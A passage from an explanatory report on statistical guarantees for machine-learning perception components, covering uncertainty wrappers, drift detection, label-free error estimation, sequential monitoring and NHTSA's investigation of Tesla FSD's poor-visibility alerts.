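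More advanced scope checks compare new inputs with those from development. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) describes one such check, SafeML, which uses statistical distances to measure how far incoming data have shifted and to estimate the resulting loss of performance. Kläs and colleagues recommend such checks but would not include them in the calculation. Testers can measure how often the checks raise false alarms on inputs within the scope, but measuring how many out-of-scope inputs the checks detect would require a representative sample of everything outside the scope, which does not exist.

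### Uncertainty wrappers

A gate with a single minimum treats all images above it alike. Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, proposed software that surrounds a trained model and attaches a separate error bound to each output. The wrapper needs no access to the inside of the model. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe its parts, which engineers build and use as follows:

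1. They list the quality factors, which are conditions that may cause errors, such as rain, a dirty lens or a long distance. For each factor they choose a way to detect it in operation, such as a rain sensor or a network trained to recognise rain.
2. They run the model on images with known answers. An algorithm then builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the quality factors that separates images with many errors from images with few. Each path through the questions ends in a "leaf", a group of images taken in similar conditions.
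3. They run the model on new images that represent the intended use, count the errors in each leaf, and calculate an upper bound on the leaf's error rate at a chosen confidence level.
4. In operation, the wrapper measures the quality factors, follows the questions to a leaf, and reports that leaf's bound along with the model's output.

For the invented sign classifier, a small tree might produce these leaves:

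| Leaf | Images | Wrong | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean lens, no rain | 4,000 | 7 | 0.33% |
| Clean lens, rain | 3,000 | 18 | 0.89% |
| Dirty lens | 500 | 20 | 5.8% |

With a limit of 1%, the gate would accept images from the two leaves with a clean lens and reject the rest. The leaves serve the same purpose as quality bands, but an algorithm chooses their boundaries from data. They also separate different causes, so engineers don't have to combine rain and dirt into one score. An expert can read the tree's questions and judge whether they make sense.

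Each bound is an average over all the images in its leaf, so it has the same weakness as the bounds for quality bands. If nobody listed low sun as a quality factor, an image with glare may fall into the "clean lens, no rain" leaf and get a bound of 0.33%. The engineers should also use the same sensors in step 3 as in the car, so that the error counts include cases in which the rain sensor is wrong.

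The bounds apply only within the intended scope, so the wrapper has a separate scope check. It might use the car's position, or the similarity between the current input and those from development, to estimate the probability s that the input is outside the scope. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* makes the worst-case assumption that outputs are never correct there. If u is the leaf's bound, the total uncertainty is

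1 − (1 − u) × (1 − s)

For the rainy leaf, u is 0.89%. If s is 0.2%, the total is 1.09%, and the gate would have to reject the image. The scope check can therefore matter as much as the tree when the error limit is strict.

The tree's uncertainty estimates can also change abruptly at the boundaries between leaves. Gerber and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector with a boundary at about 15 metres. Pedestrians at 14.9 and 15.1 metres may get very different uncertainties, although the detector's real error rate hardly changes over those 20 centimetres. The bounds remain statistically valid because each describes its whole leaf, but a small measurement error can move an image from one leaf to another.

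They used images from a driving simulator to test five ways of smoothing these edges. One was a "fuzzy" tree, in which an image near a boundary belongs partly to both sides and gets a weighted average of their uncertainties. All five produced smoother estimates but took more computation and were harder to interpret. Random forests, which average the results of many trees, were the most promising, though they improved some measures of quality and worsened others. For a guarantee, smoothing may be a bigger problem than the sharp edges, because a smoothed value needs its own test. Unlike a leaf's bound, it does not come from a specific group of images in which engineers counted the errors.

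### A wrapper for traffic signs

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes a wrapper for a network that reads German traffic signs. The researchers started with 1,307 series of images, each showing one sign as a car approaches it. They used software to add nine image deficits: rain, darkness, haze, natural backlight, artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur. For calibration and testing, they drew realistic combinations of these deficits from 2.7 million situations based on German weather records and street locations.

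The network misread 7.89% of single images. Groß and colleagues then took a majority vote over its readings of the images of a sign received so far, up to ten. This lowered the error rate to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% after the tenth image.

A vote needs its own uncertainty estimate, so Groß and colleagues gave the decision tree four extra facts about each series of images: the share of answers that agree with the current vote, the number of images so far, the number of different answers, and the summed certainty of the agreeing answers. Multiplying the uncertainties of the single images would give far too low an estimate, because errors on images of the same sign are not independent.

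They compared the methods by their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability of an error and what happened, counted as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Lower is better:

| Answer | Source of the uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Single image | Ordinary wrapper | 0.0661 |
| Vote | Ordinary wrapper, current image only | 0.0498 |
| Vote | Product of all uncertainties | 0.0490 |
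| Vote | Lowest uncertainty so far | 0.0481 |
| Vote | Highest uncertainty so far | 0.0588 |
| Vote | New wrapper | 0.0356 |

The score fell from 0.0661 to 0.0356, but slightly more than half of the drop came from the vote, which made the answers themselves more accurate. A method that gives every vote the average error rate of 5.57% would score 0.0526. The ordinary wrapper is only slightly better than that when it judges votes, taking the highest uncertainty is worse, and the new wrapper is clearly better. The new wrapper reached its best score with just two of the four extra facts, the share of agreeing answers and their summed certainty.

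The new wrapper's lowest bound on the error rate was 0.72%, at a confidence level of 99.9%, and it applied to 65.9% of cases. That would meet the invented buyer's limit of 1%. But if the car accepted only these cases, it would have no reading in the other 34.1%, and the buyer allows only 15% of images to fall below the minimum quality.

### How much data a bound of 0.0072 needs

If a leaf contains no errors, the number of independent cases n that it needs for this bound follows from the usual calculation:

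0.9928ⁿ ≤ 0.001, so n ≥ ln 0.001 / ln 0.9928 ≈ 956

A leaf with errors needs more calibration images. Groß and colleagues required at least 200 in each leaf, but a leaf with only 200 can't give a bound below 3.4% even if every answer is right, so the low bound must come from a much larger leaf.

The calibration data contain many images, but the errors on them are probably not independent. Groß and colleagues made 28 damaged copies of each of 392 series and kept ten images from each copy, which gives 109,760 images, but all 28 copies of a series show the same sign on the same approach.

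In the extreme case, errors would depend only on the sign. The calibration set would then provide only 392 independent results, which even with no errors would support a bound of only 0.017 at 99.9% confidence. The true dependence is probably somewhere between this case and full independence. If errors on the same sign had a correlation of 0.1, the whole calibration set would be equivalent to about 3,800 independent images, using the formula for repeated images from the discussion of testing with 280 images per series. A correlation of 0.5 would make it equivalent to about 780, which is too few to support a bound of 0.0072 even with no errors.

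Groß and colleagues recognise that errors within a series depend strongly on each other, and say this is why multiplying uncertainties fails. Yet they describe a calibration that counts the samples in each leaf, and mention no correction for this dependence. The stated confidence level of 99.9% is therefore probably too high. When they tested the wrapper on another 392 series, they measured no overconfidence, meaning that its stated uncertainties were not too low. This is good evidence that the bounds were about right for this kind of data, but it doesn't establish 99.9% confidence.

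They also left out the scope check, because they had chosen all the images from within the intended scope. The bound of 0.0072 therefore assumes that the car is in Germany and encounters only types of sign that the network was trained to recognize.

*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes wrappers for networks that identify types of white blood cell from laser measurements. The quality factors included how many similar cells the sample contained and whether the network had given neighbouring cells the same label. Adding up the wrapper's uncertainties can give a doctor a range for the number of cells of each type, instead of a single count.

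The calibration data contained about 2.3 million measurements from only 33 people. If errors depended entirely on the person, 33 results without an error would show only that the error rate was at most 13%, at the study's confidence level of 99%. All the donors were healthy, but doctors use such counts to look for immune disorders. A patient's blood might be outside the scope, and this wrapper had no scope check to detect that.

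### Wrapper research since 2024

These studies all involve researchers from Fraunhofer IESE, the German institute where Kläs works. So does *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023), which compares the wrapper with conformal prediction, the method that outputs a set of possible answers. In that comparison, the wrapper was more reliable for judging a single answer, a task conformal prediction was not designed for. For sets of answers, a combination of the two adapted best to individual inputs.

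Since then, some of the work has moved into standards. According to Fraunhofer IESE, the German specification DIN SPEC 92005 has been available since January 2024. It contains requirements for measuring uncertainty in machine learning and uses wrappers as an example of how to meet them. Kläs was deputy chairman of the group that wrote it. Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty* project supports the development of the international specification ISO/IEC TS 25223. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* reports that the institute has also applied a wrapper to an existing component from the automotive engineering company IAV.

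*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a related method from another institute that also measures conditions outside the model. Its example is a car that parks itself and has to detect pedestrians. The method starts from possible accidents and works back to conditions that could contribute to them, such as light, rain and fog. These go into a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link. In operation, the car enters its current measurements, and the network calculates how likely the detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is. The result depends on the probabilities in the diagram, whereas a wrapper's bound comes directly from counted errors.

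They also use decision trees to refine the limits of the operating conditions from simulated drives. Some of the resulting rules look odd. At high speed in heavy rain, one rule allows the car to operate only when the fog value is at most 2,615. Their table gives fog as visibility in metres, so if the rule uses the same unit, it allows driving in poor visibility and forbids it in good visibility. An algorithm can easily learn such a rule from a small or unbalanced set of drives. An expert can spot it in a decision tree, but would find that much harder in a neural network.

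### Using the model's own confidence

A gate could instead use the classifier's confidence score and accept only answers that score, say, 0.95 or more. This takes almost no extra computation, and the score may fall for reasons that nobody listed as a quality factor.

There is some evidence in favour of such gates. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) examined models that label each pixel of an image as object or background. One measure of their uncertainty is how much the results differ when the model is run on several altered versions of an image. This measure separated wrong pixels from right ones with a score of 0.913 on the hardest of five sample images and 0.842 on the easiest, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The average uncertainty was also higher on the harder images. Both results would help a gate, which matters most on difficult inputs. But all five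 images came from the same dataset, so they are weak evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tested a traffic-sign classifier on signs outside its 41 known types. The classifier has to choose one of the 41, and it labelled two large direction boards "direction" with 52% and 50% confidence. A gate requiring at least 95% confidence would have rejected both, while a check of sharpness or brightness might have accepted them. But two examples can't show how often the classifier assigns high confidence to an unfamiliar sign, which is the case a gate most needs to catch.

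The model's confidence is also a poor condition to put in a contract, because a camera supplier can promise that 85% of images will have a q of 0.6 or more, but can't promise how confident someone else's classifier will be. The confidence scores may change whenever the developers retrain the network. It makes more sense to use q for the condition in the contract and the model's confidence as an additional check, and to test the error rate among inputs that pass both.

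### Checking a landing system's answers

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) describe a vision system for landing aircraft that uses a model's uncertainty without relying on it alone. They trained a network to find the four corners of a runway in a camera image. For each corner, the network outputs a position and a standard deviation, which expresses how far off the position is likely to be. On 1,261 validation images, the version they studied most closely had an average error of 0.8 pixels. Its standard deviations were nearly right, though the researchers suggest increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use.

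Valentin and colleagues warn that these uncertainties are reliable only for the kind of images the network handles well. On unfamiliar images, the network may report very low uncertainty and still be badly wrong. They therefore added a geometric check, adapted from a method satellite receivers use to detect faulty signals.

Software uses the known positions of the runway corners and the four corners the network located in the image to calculate the best-fitting aircraft position and orientation. It then calculates where the corners should appear in the image from there and compares these points with the corners the network located. Four corners give eight coordinates, two more than needed to solve for the six unknowns of position and orientation, so the check can detect inconsistencies between the corners.

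The software divides each mismatch by the stated uncertainty, squares the results and adds them up, with a correction for the fitting. If the network's errors follow the stated uncertainties, the total has a chi-squared distribution. With two degrees of freedom, it exceeds 9.21 1% of the time, so an alarm at that level would reject 1% of good images. If the stated uncertainties are too small, the check will raise more false alarms, and if they are too large, it will miss more faults.

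To test this, Valentin and colleagues simulated a mistake they had seen the network make, in which it placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. They applied the same shift to all the validation images, and the totals were clearly separate from those for normal images. The test did not cover smaller errors, which would be harder to detect.

The check can detect a fault only when the corners are inconsistent with each other. Valentin and colleagues note that it gets weaker as the errors of the four corners become more alike, and that it can't detect a fault if they are perfectly correlated. For example, if the network found the corners of a parallel runway of the same size, they would be perfectly consistent, and the software would calculate a plausible but wrong position for the aircraft. Good image quality would not prevent this mistake, but a comparison with satellite positioning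 could reveal it.

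## Keeping the guarantee valid as data change

After a component passes its test, cameras age, drivers take the cars to other roads, and road authorities introduce new signs. Such drift can make a guarantee false even if nobody changes the classifier.

A car can detect blur or a missing field in a single input, but it needs many inputs to detect drift. One foggy image is no evidence of drift, because the test also included fog, but many images can show that fog has become more common than it was in the test. A limit on drift therefore has to specify a distance, a reference set and a window length. The distance is a formula for how much two collections of inputs differ. The reference set is the collection to compare against, usually the test images, and the window length is the number of recent inputs in the comparison.

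### Three kinds of drift

An ageing sensor changes how the same scene looks. If the lens clouds over, a sign that used to score 0.9 on q may score 0.8. A quality measure can often detect this, and cleaning or replacing the part fixes it.

The mix of inputs can also change even if each kind of input looks the same as before. For example, winter brings more night driving, and a sales campaign may put more cars in the mountains. A larger share of poor images also raises the error rate among the images the gate accepts.

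The third kind is a change in meaning, or concept drift, where the correct output for an input changes. Suppose a road authority redesigns a sign that makes up 2% of all signs, and the classifier always misreads the new version. The error rate rises from 0.5% to about 2.5%, although the new signs are clean and sharp and score 0.95 on q. In a purer case, a country lowers the default speed limit in towns. The sign at the edge of town looks the same, but a component that reports the limit is now wrong every time.

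The same change in the data can have different causes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. If recorded listening falls, customers may have lost interest, and more of them will cancel. But a database fault may instead have filled in zeros for customers who listen as much as ever. The first cause may call for retraining the model, and the second for fixing the fault.

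### Measuring the distance between two sets of inputs

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest difference, over all values x, between the share of q scores at or below x in the reference set and the share in the window. Plotting these shares against x gives a cumulative curve for each set. The Wasserstein distance is the area between the two curves, which equals the average amount by which the scores would have to move to turn one set into the other.

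Take the sign classifier's usual mix of q scores, spread evenly within each band and below 0.6, and two possible changes:

| Change | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images below 0.6 rises from 10% to 30% | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Every score falls by 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The first distance is the same for both changes, but the second is twice as large for the foggy month. A limit of "0.15" is therefore ambiguous unless the contract specifies which distance it uses.

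The window length matters because shorter windows differ more from the reference set by chance. With a large reference set and independent images, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance for a window of n images exceeds about 1.36/√n in one window out of twenty, even without drift. This threshold is 0.19 for 50 images and 0.04 for 1,000. The foggy month would barely show up with a window of 50 images. It would be clear with 1,000, but detected later.

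### SafeML and the scope compliance estimate

SafeML, the scope check mentioned earlier, uses several such distances. *Keep your Distance* (2022) added ways to choose the sample size and the threshold, which the original method left open. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023), in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, then replaced the threshold with a curve that converts a distance into an expected error rate. For a network that reads German traffic signs, they proceeded as follows:

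1. They trained the network on the original images, where it reached 99.6% accuracy on validation data.
2. They took half of the test images and added frost to a quarter of these, fog to another quarter, and both to the rest.
3. They arranged images in batches of 50 so that the share of correct answers ran from 0 to 100%.
4. They measured each batch's distance from the training data. Single pixels worked poorly, so they used the network's last layer, condensed to 11 numbers per image, and averaged the distances for these.
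5. They fitted a quadratic curve from distance to error rate, with limits at 0 and 1.

In operation, software collects 50 inputs, measures their distance and reads the expected error rate from the curve. Farhad and colleagues rejected a batch if this rate was above 50%:

| Damage in the evaluation images | Distance | Rejected | Wrongly rejected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost and fog, as in calibration | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 11 | 0 | 1 |
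| Frost and fog, as in calibration | Wasserstein | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| Frost and snow | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 14 | 7 | 3 |
| Frost and snow | Wasserstein | 20 | 13 | 1 |
| Motion and defocus blur | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Motion and defocus blur | Wasserstein | 16 | 8 | 0 |

The method missed few bad batches even when the damage was new, but in those cases many of its rejections were wrong. The numbers are small and not entirely consistent. For frost and fog, the results for six distance measures imply from 8 to 12 bad batches, although all six were presumably tested on the same batches.

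The bigger limitation for a guarantee is that the estimates are too coarse for low error rates. At an error rate of 1%, a batch of 50 contains half an error on average, so a curve fitted to such batches cannot distinguish 0.5% from 1.5%. It can detect inputs that are very different from the training data. In a demonstration in Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)*, ten batches of traffic signs received estimates from 0 to 0.11, and ten batches of house numbers received estimates from 0.88 to 1. For a person detector trained on everyday photographs, street scenes received about 0.44. Fraunhofer IESE reports no measured error rate for the street scenes, so the detector may have worked better on them than the estimate suggests.

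The distance between the original and current data doesn't reliably show how much harm a change does. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) altered pictures of handwritten digits with motion blur, zigzag lines or a displacement of the digit. Only displacement consistently harmed their network, although it looks the least harmful to a person. In Leest and colleagues' example, one database fault affected a substantial share of customers, but repairing it would have brought little benefit.

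### Estimating the error rate without labels

Counting errors requires correct answers, or labels, which people usually have to supply. Several methods try to estimate the error rate from the model's confidence instead. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known early one. Developers set a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled test images below it equals the error rate on those images. If the sign classifier errs on 2.45% of the test images, 2.45% of them fall below the threshold. If 6% of new images fall below the same threshold a month later, the estimated error rate is 6%.

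For one network, the estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on new versions of ImageNet and 3.9 points on small photographs with artificial damage. The estimates were much worse when known classes contained unfamiliar members, like a new breed in the class "dog". The average error was 18.3 points on one such collection, of inanimate objects.

Garg and colleagues also proved that no such method works for every kind of change. A small example shows why. Suppose a classifier distinguishes only signs for 60 and 80. The test set contains equal numbers of each, and the classifier misreads 2% of the 60 signs and 20% of the 80 signs. It therefore answers "80" for 41% of the images and has an error rate of 11%. On a new road network, it answers "80" for 64.4% of the images. There are at least two possible explanations:

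- **Label shift:** 80% of the signs are now 80 signs, and the classifier misreads each type as often as before. The error rate is 16.4%.
- **Covariate shift:** the images have changed, but an answer of "60" or "80" is as likely to be right as before. The error rate is 7.6%.

Unlabelled images can't show whether the error rate has risen or fallen, so every method has to assume something about how the data have changed. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), for instance, estimates the new mix of classes by assuming that each class still looks the same.

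Leest and colleagues measured the cost of a wrong assumption on their customer data. They estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false predictions of cancellation. The average errors of the estimates were:

| What changed | Assume nothing changed | Assume customers changed | Assume recording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
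| Recording, through a database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changes happened at once, assuming that nothing had changed gave the best of the three estimates. Leest and colleagues' own method uses records from the data pipeline, such as whether a database lookup succeeded, to reproduce each fault on old labelled data, then reweights those data to match the new customers. This method generally had the lowest errors, but in a twelve-week illustration it missed a sharp deterioration in the eighth week, when the share of customers cancelling almost doubled.

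Other recent methods reduce the errors but still depend on assumptions. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust confidence separately for each class, because networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. They also combine several confidence scores. Across three classification tasks, their estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for the best earlier method. They call the transfer of these adjustments to new data "an assumption, not a guarantee", and recommend checking a small labelled sample after severe changes. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) estimates the error rates of radar detectors, and most estimates from its better method were within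 10 percentage points of the true rate.

An estimate that is off by three percentage points can't confirm that a 1% limit is met, but a carmaker can still use it as an early warning that it should label more images.

### Watching the error rate continuously

When labels are available, the simplest monitor repeats a statistical test whenever new results arrive. This produces too many false alarms, because each repetition of a test with a 5% false-alarm rate is another chance for a false alarm. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) repeated such a test on scores from an AI judge, a language model that rates another AI system's answers. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

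Sequential tests avoid this, and some of them work like a bet. Suppose the sign classifier had an error rate of 0.5% on accepted images, and the carmaker wants to know if it rises to 1.5%. The monitor starts with a stake of 1. For each labelled image, it multiplies the stake by the probability of the result at 1.5%, divided by its probability at 0.5%:

wrong: 0.015 / 0.005 = 3

right: 0.985 / 0.995 ≈ 0.99

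If the error rate is still 0.5%, the average factor is exactly 1, so the stake does not grow on average. By a theorem of Jean Ville, the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. The carmaker can therefore check the stake after every image, for years, and the risk of ever raising a false alarm stays at or below 5%.

*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives a formula for the expected delay: the logarithm of 1 divided by the false-alarm rate, divided by the average information per observation. If the error rate is 1.5% from the start, this gives

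ln 20 / 0.00653 ≈ 459 labelled images

The true average is slightly higher because the last error usually raises the stake above 20. With the same bets, a more serious fault shows up sooner, after only about 30 images at an error rate of 10%.

The delay is longer if the drift starts late. During 1,000 images at the old error rate, the stake typically shrinks to about 0.01, and recovering from that takes about 700 more images. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) addresses this by spreading the stake over many possible starting times. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every observation and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This gives a weaker guarantee, which covers only the average time between false alarms. In *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), a monthly monitor for loan-risk models runs for at least 20 months on average before a false alarm at the 5% level.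 To keep false alarms at least 10,000 labelled images apart on average, the sign monitor would need a threshold of 10,000 instead of 20, and the expected delay would rise to about 1,400 images.

The monitor should also allow for uncertainty about the old error rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas calculate an upper bound on it from the original test, and a lower bound, valid at all times, on the average error rate in operation. They raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The method ignores harmless changes and allows any kind of drift, but it assumes that the observations are independent. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the labels with a second model that predicts which inputs have large errors. Its false-alarm limit holds only if the second model does not wrongly flag more inputs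 in operation than in the original data. Fog could break this assumption if it made images look difficult but the classifier still read them correctly.

A monitor's limit on false alarms can fail on real data when its assumptions don't hold. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) ran a sequential monitor on real forecasting data. Its 5% false-alarm limit required the order of the scores to carry no information. Under that condition, at most about 7 of 135 runs should have raised an alarm, but all of them did. On artificial scores that met the condition, at most 1 of 60 runs raised an alarm, so the calculation was sound. But the complete forecasting system raised an alarm in all 60 runs even on artificial data without drift. Each alarm automatically changed the forecasting software's settings, which made the errors several times worse on one dataset. For the sign classifier,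 engineers should therefore label images drawn at random from many cars, and a person should confirm an alarm before software retrains the network.

Labels can drift too. If the carmaker uses a larger model to label images, an update to that model may look like a change in the classifier. To detect this, Li has the labelling model regularly rescore a fixed set of examples with human labels. The classifier can't affect those scores, so a change in them must come from the labelling model. After an unannounced switch to a newer version of the labelling model, this check correctly identified it as the cause in all 60 runs.

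### What labelled checks cost

A carmaker might prefer a single check of fixed size. To notice a rise in the error rate from p₀ = 0.5% to p₁ = 1.5% with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of success, the usual approximation gives

n = (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)² ≈ 740

An exact binomial calculation gives slightly more, about 780 images. The images must be independent, and setting a limit for every quality band requires this many in each band, but software can select images by q before anyone labels them.

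While people collect and label the images, the classifier keeps making mistakes. Suppose the whole fleet reads a million signs a day. An increase of one percentage point means 10,000 extra wrong readings daily:

| Images labelled per day | Days until 740 | Extra wrong readings by then |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 37 | 370,000 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 74,000 |
| 740 | 1 | 10,000 |

The carmaker can also start with the number of extra errors it can tolerate and calculate how many images it has to label. If it can tolerate 10,000, it has to label 740 images a day. For a speed display that a driver can ignore, 74,000 extra errors across a fleet may be acceptable. For automatic braking, a few could be fatal, so the system needs a second sensor or another safeguard that works before anyone has counted the errors.

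Labels produced by software can shorten the delay. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine many such labels with a few true ones and still prove a limit on false alarms. For traffic signs, the software could use the classifier's reading at 10 metres as a provisional label for the image taken at 50 metres. People would still need to label some images, because the provisional labels would miss a redesigned sign that the classifier misreads at both distances.

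### What to repeat after a change

Some changes are deliberate, and engineers can test for their effects before the cars use the new version:

| Change | Repeat | Usually keep |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Error counts in every band, the minimum q, calibration of prediction sets and wrappers, proofs, confidence thresholds | The software that computes q, the camera's share of good images |
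| New camera or image processing | The share of images that reach the minimum, error counts in every band, the reference set for drift | Proofs about the unchanged network on the old images |
| New country or site | The list of signs, error counts on local images, the gate's errors with the local mix, the reference set | The software that computes q, proofs on the old images |

Retraining also affects any drift monitor that uses the network's last layer, as the scope compliance estimate does, because the same images produce different values there. Engineers have to refit its curve even if the roads and cameras are unchanged.

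A retrained network needs new test images if the developers used errors on the old ones to improve it. Frequent retraining also gives a supplier repeated chances to pass by luck, just as trying several versions of q does. If twelve monthly versions all have error rates just above the limit, the chance that at least one passes a 95% test is up to 46%. To keep this chance below 5%, the buyer could test each of the twelve versions at 99.6% confidence, which raises the minimum number of error-free images per band from 299 to 546.

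Images from a new camera may get the same q as before but be harder to read, for example because the camera's software sharpens noise as well as edges. The old minimum of 0.8 is then unsupported until testers have counted errors on the new camera's images. A new site requires a new test even if the sensor is identical, as with Heyn's arc detector. If local images are scarce, the operator can run the component there without acting on its outputs until people have labelled enough images.

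## Two deployed systems judged by their conditions

Tesla's driver assistance and automated screening for diabetic eye disease both rely on camera images and check for images too poor to use. Public documents show what the makers promised, what input they required, how the products checked it, and what happened to drivers and patients. Neither product came with a limit on errors for images above a stated quality, but one of the screening tests came fairly close.

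### Tesla's cameras in fog and glare

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, drives the car while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, leaving FSD to rely on cameras alone, it sent its cars a software update with a "degradation detection system". This input gate is meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver, who is the fallback.

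The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating this system in October 2024 after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had linked nine crashes to the problem, with one death and one injury. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in each of which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

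NHTSA still calls this an alleged defect. On 18 March 2026 it moved the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents. NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome by early December 2026.

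Tesla started work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. It apparently would not have changed the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it was also concerned about the updated version. Tesla has also said that a newer technique, "direct photon counting", eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare, but even if it does, fog and dust can still hide a car.

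Tesla's public statements give no minimum visibility. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to the company, lists 15 examples of these statements. Tesla's website says that FSD "Drives for You", with a footnote saying that active supervision is required and the car is not autonomous. When someone posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla also wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

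Tesla holds that the driver has to supervise FSD at all times. On that view, Tesla breaks no promise when an alert comes late. But supervision works much better if drivers know when the cameras' view is poor, since a person may see a car through glare that blinds a camera and assume that FSD has detected it too. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits or that they had to intervene.

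The nine crashes are good evidence that the gate can fail, but they don't show how often it does. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. The public documents also don't include how often FSD handled fog or glare successfully or warned the driver in time.

### What the regulator asked for

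The letter of 2 July 2026 contains 24 numbered requests, many of which would suit any buyer who has to judge an input gate:

| What a judge needs to know | What NHTSA requested |
|---|---|
| Where the component stops working | Conditions that impair FSD, and conditions it cannot recognise |
| How much poor input harms it | Maximum distances for detecting and classifying objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare |
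| How often the gate is wrong | Its threshold, and counts of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases |
| What evidence supports the gate | The number of fog, glare and dust examples in its training and test data |
| How quickly it reacts | Times from the condition coming into view to its recognition, from detection to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement |
| Whether the driver notices | The form of each alert, whether the driver can dismiss it, and any studies of drivers |

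The distances and times matter because together they determine how fast a car can safely drive. A car with speed v that starts to brake after t seconds and then slows at a rate a needs this distance to stop:

v × t + v² / (2a)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a car's camera detects a stopped vehicle at 150 metres in clear air and at 60 metres in fog. The software brakes after half a second and slows the car by 6 metres per second every second. The car can stop in time from 142 km/h in clear air but only from 86 km/h in fog. If the software instead alerts the driver at 60 metres, and the driver takes two seconds to brake, the limit is about 63 km/h. A minimum visibility for such a system therefore has to come with a maximum speed.

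Some of NHTSA's requests could be more exact. A "maximum" detection distance doesn't indicate how reliable detection is at that distance, so a camera that detects one in ten stopped cars at 100 metres could be said to have a 100-metre range. The distance at which FSD detects 99% of stopped cars, with a confidence level, would be more useful. NHTSA also asks for monthly mileage by driving mode but not by visibility, so even a complete answer might not be enough to calculate a crash rate in fog.

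The letter defines reduced visibility partly by its effect, as light or airborne matter that the car can't clear and that keeps the system from classifying objects properly. This definition makes sense for finding relevant crashes, but it would be circular as a condition in a guarantee, like the scratch levels defined by whether AI perception can tolerate them. NHTSA partly avoids this problem by also asking for physical measures such as visibility range and fog density.

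Other requests concern changes that could have weakened the gate. NHTSA wants to know what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether this led to more missed cases. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Correctly detecting fog is of little use if the driver doesn't notice the alert, though there could be a good reason for the change, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often. Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026.

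### An eye test that can decline to answer

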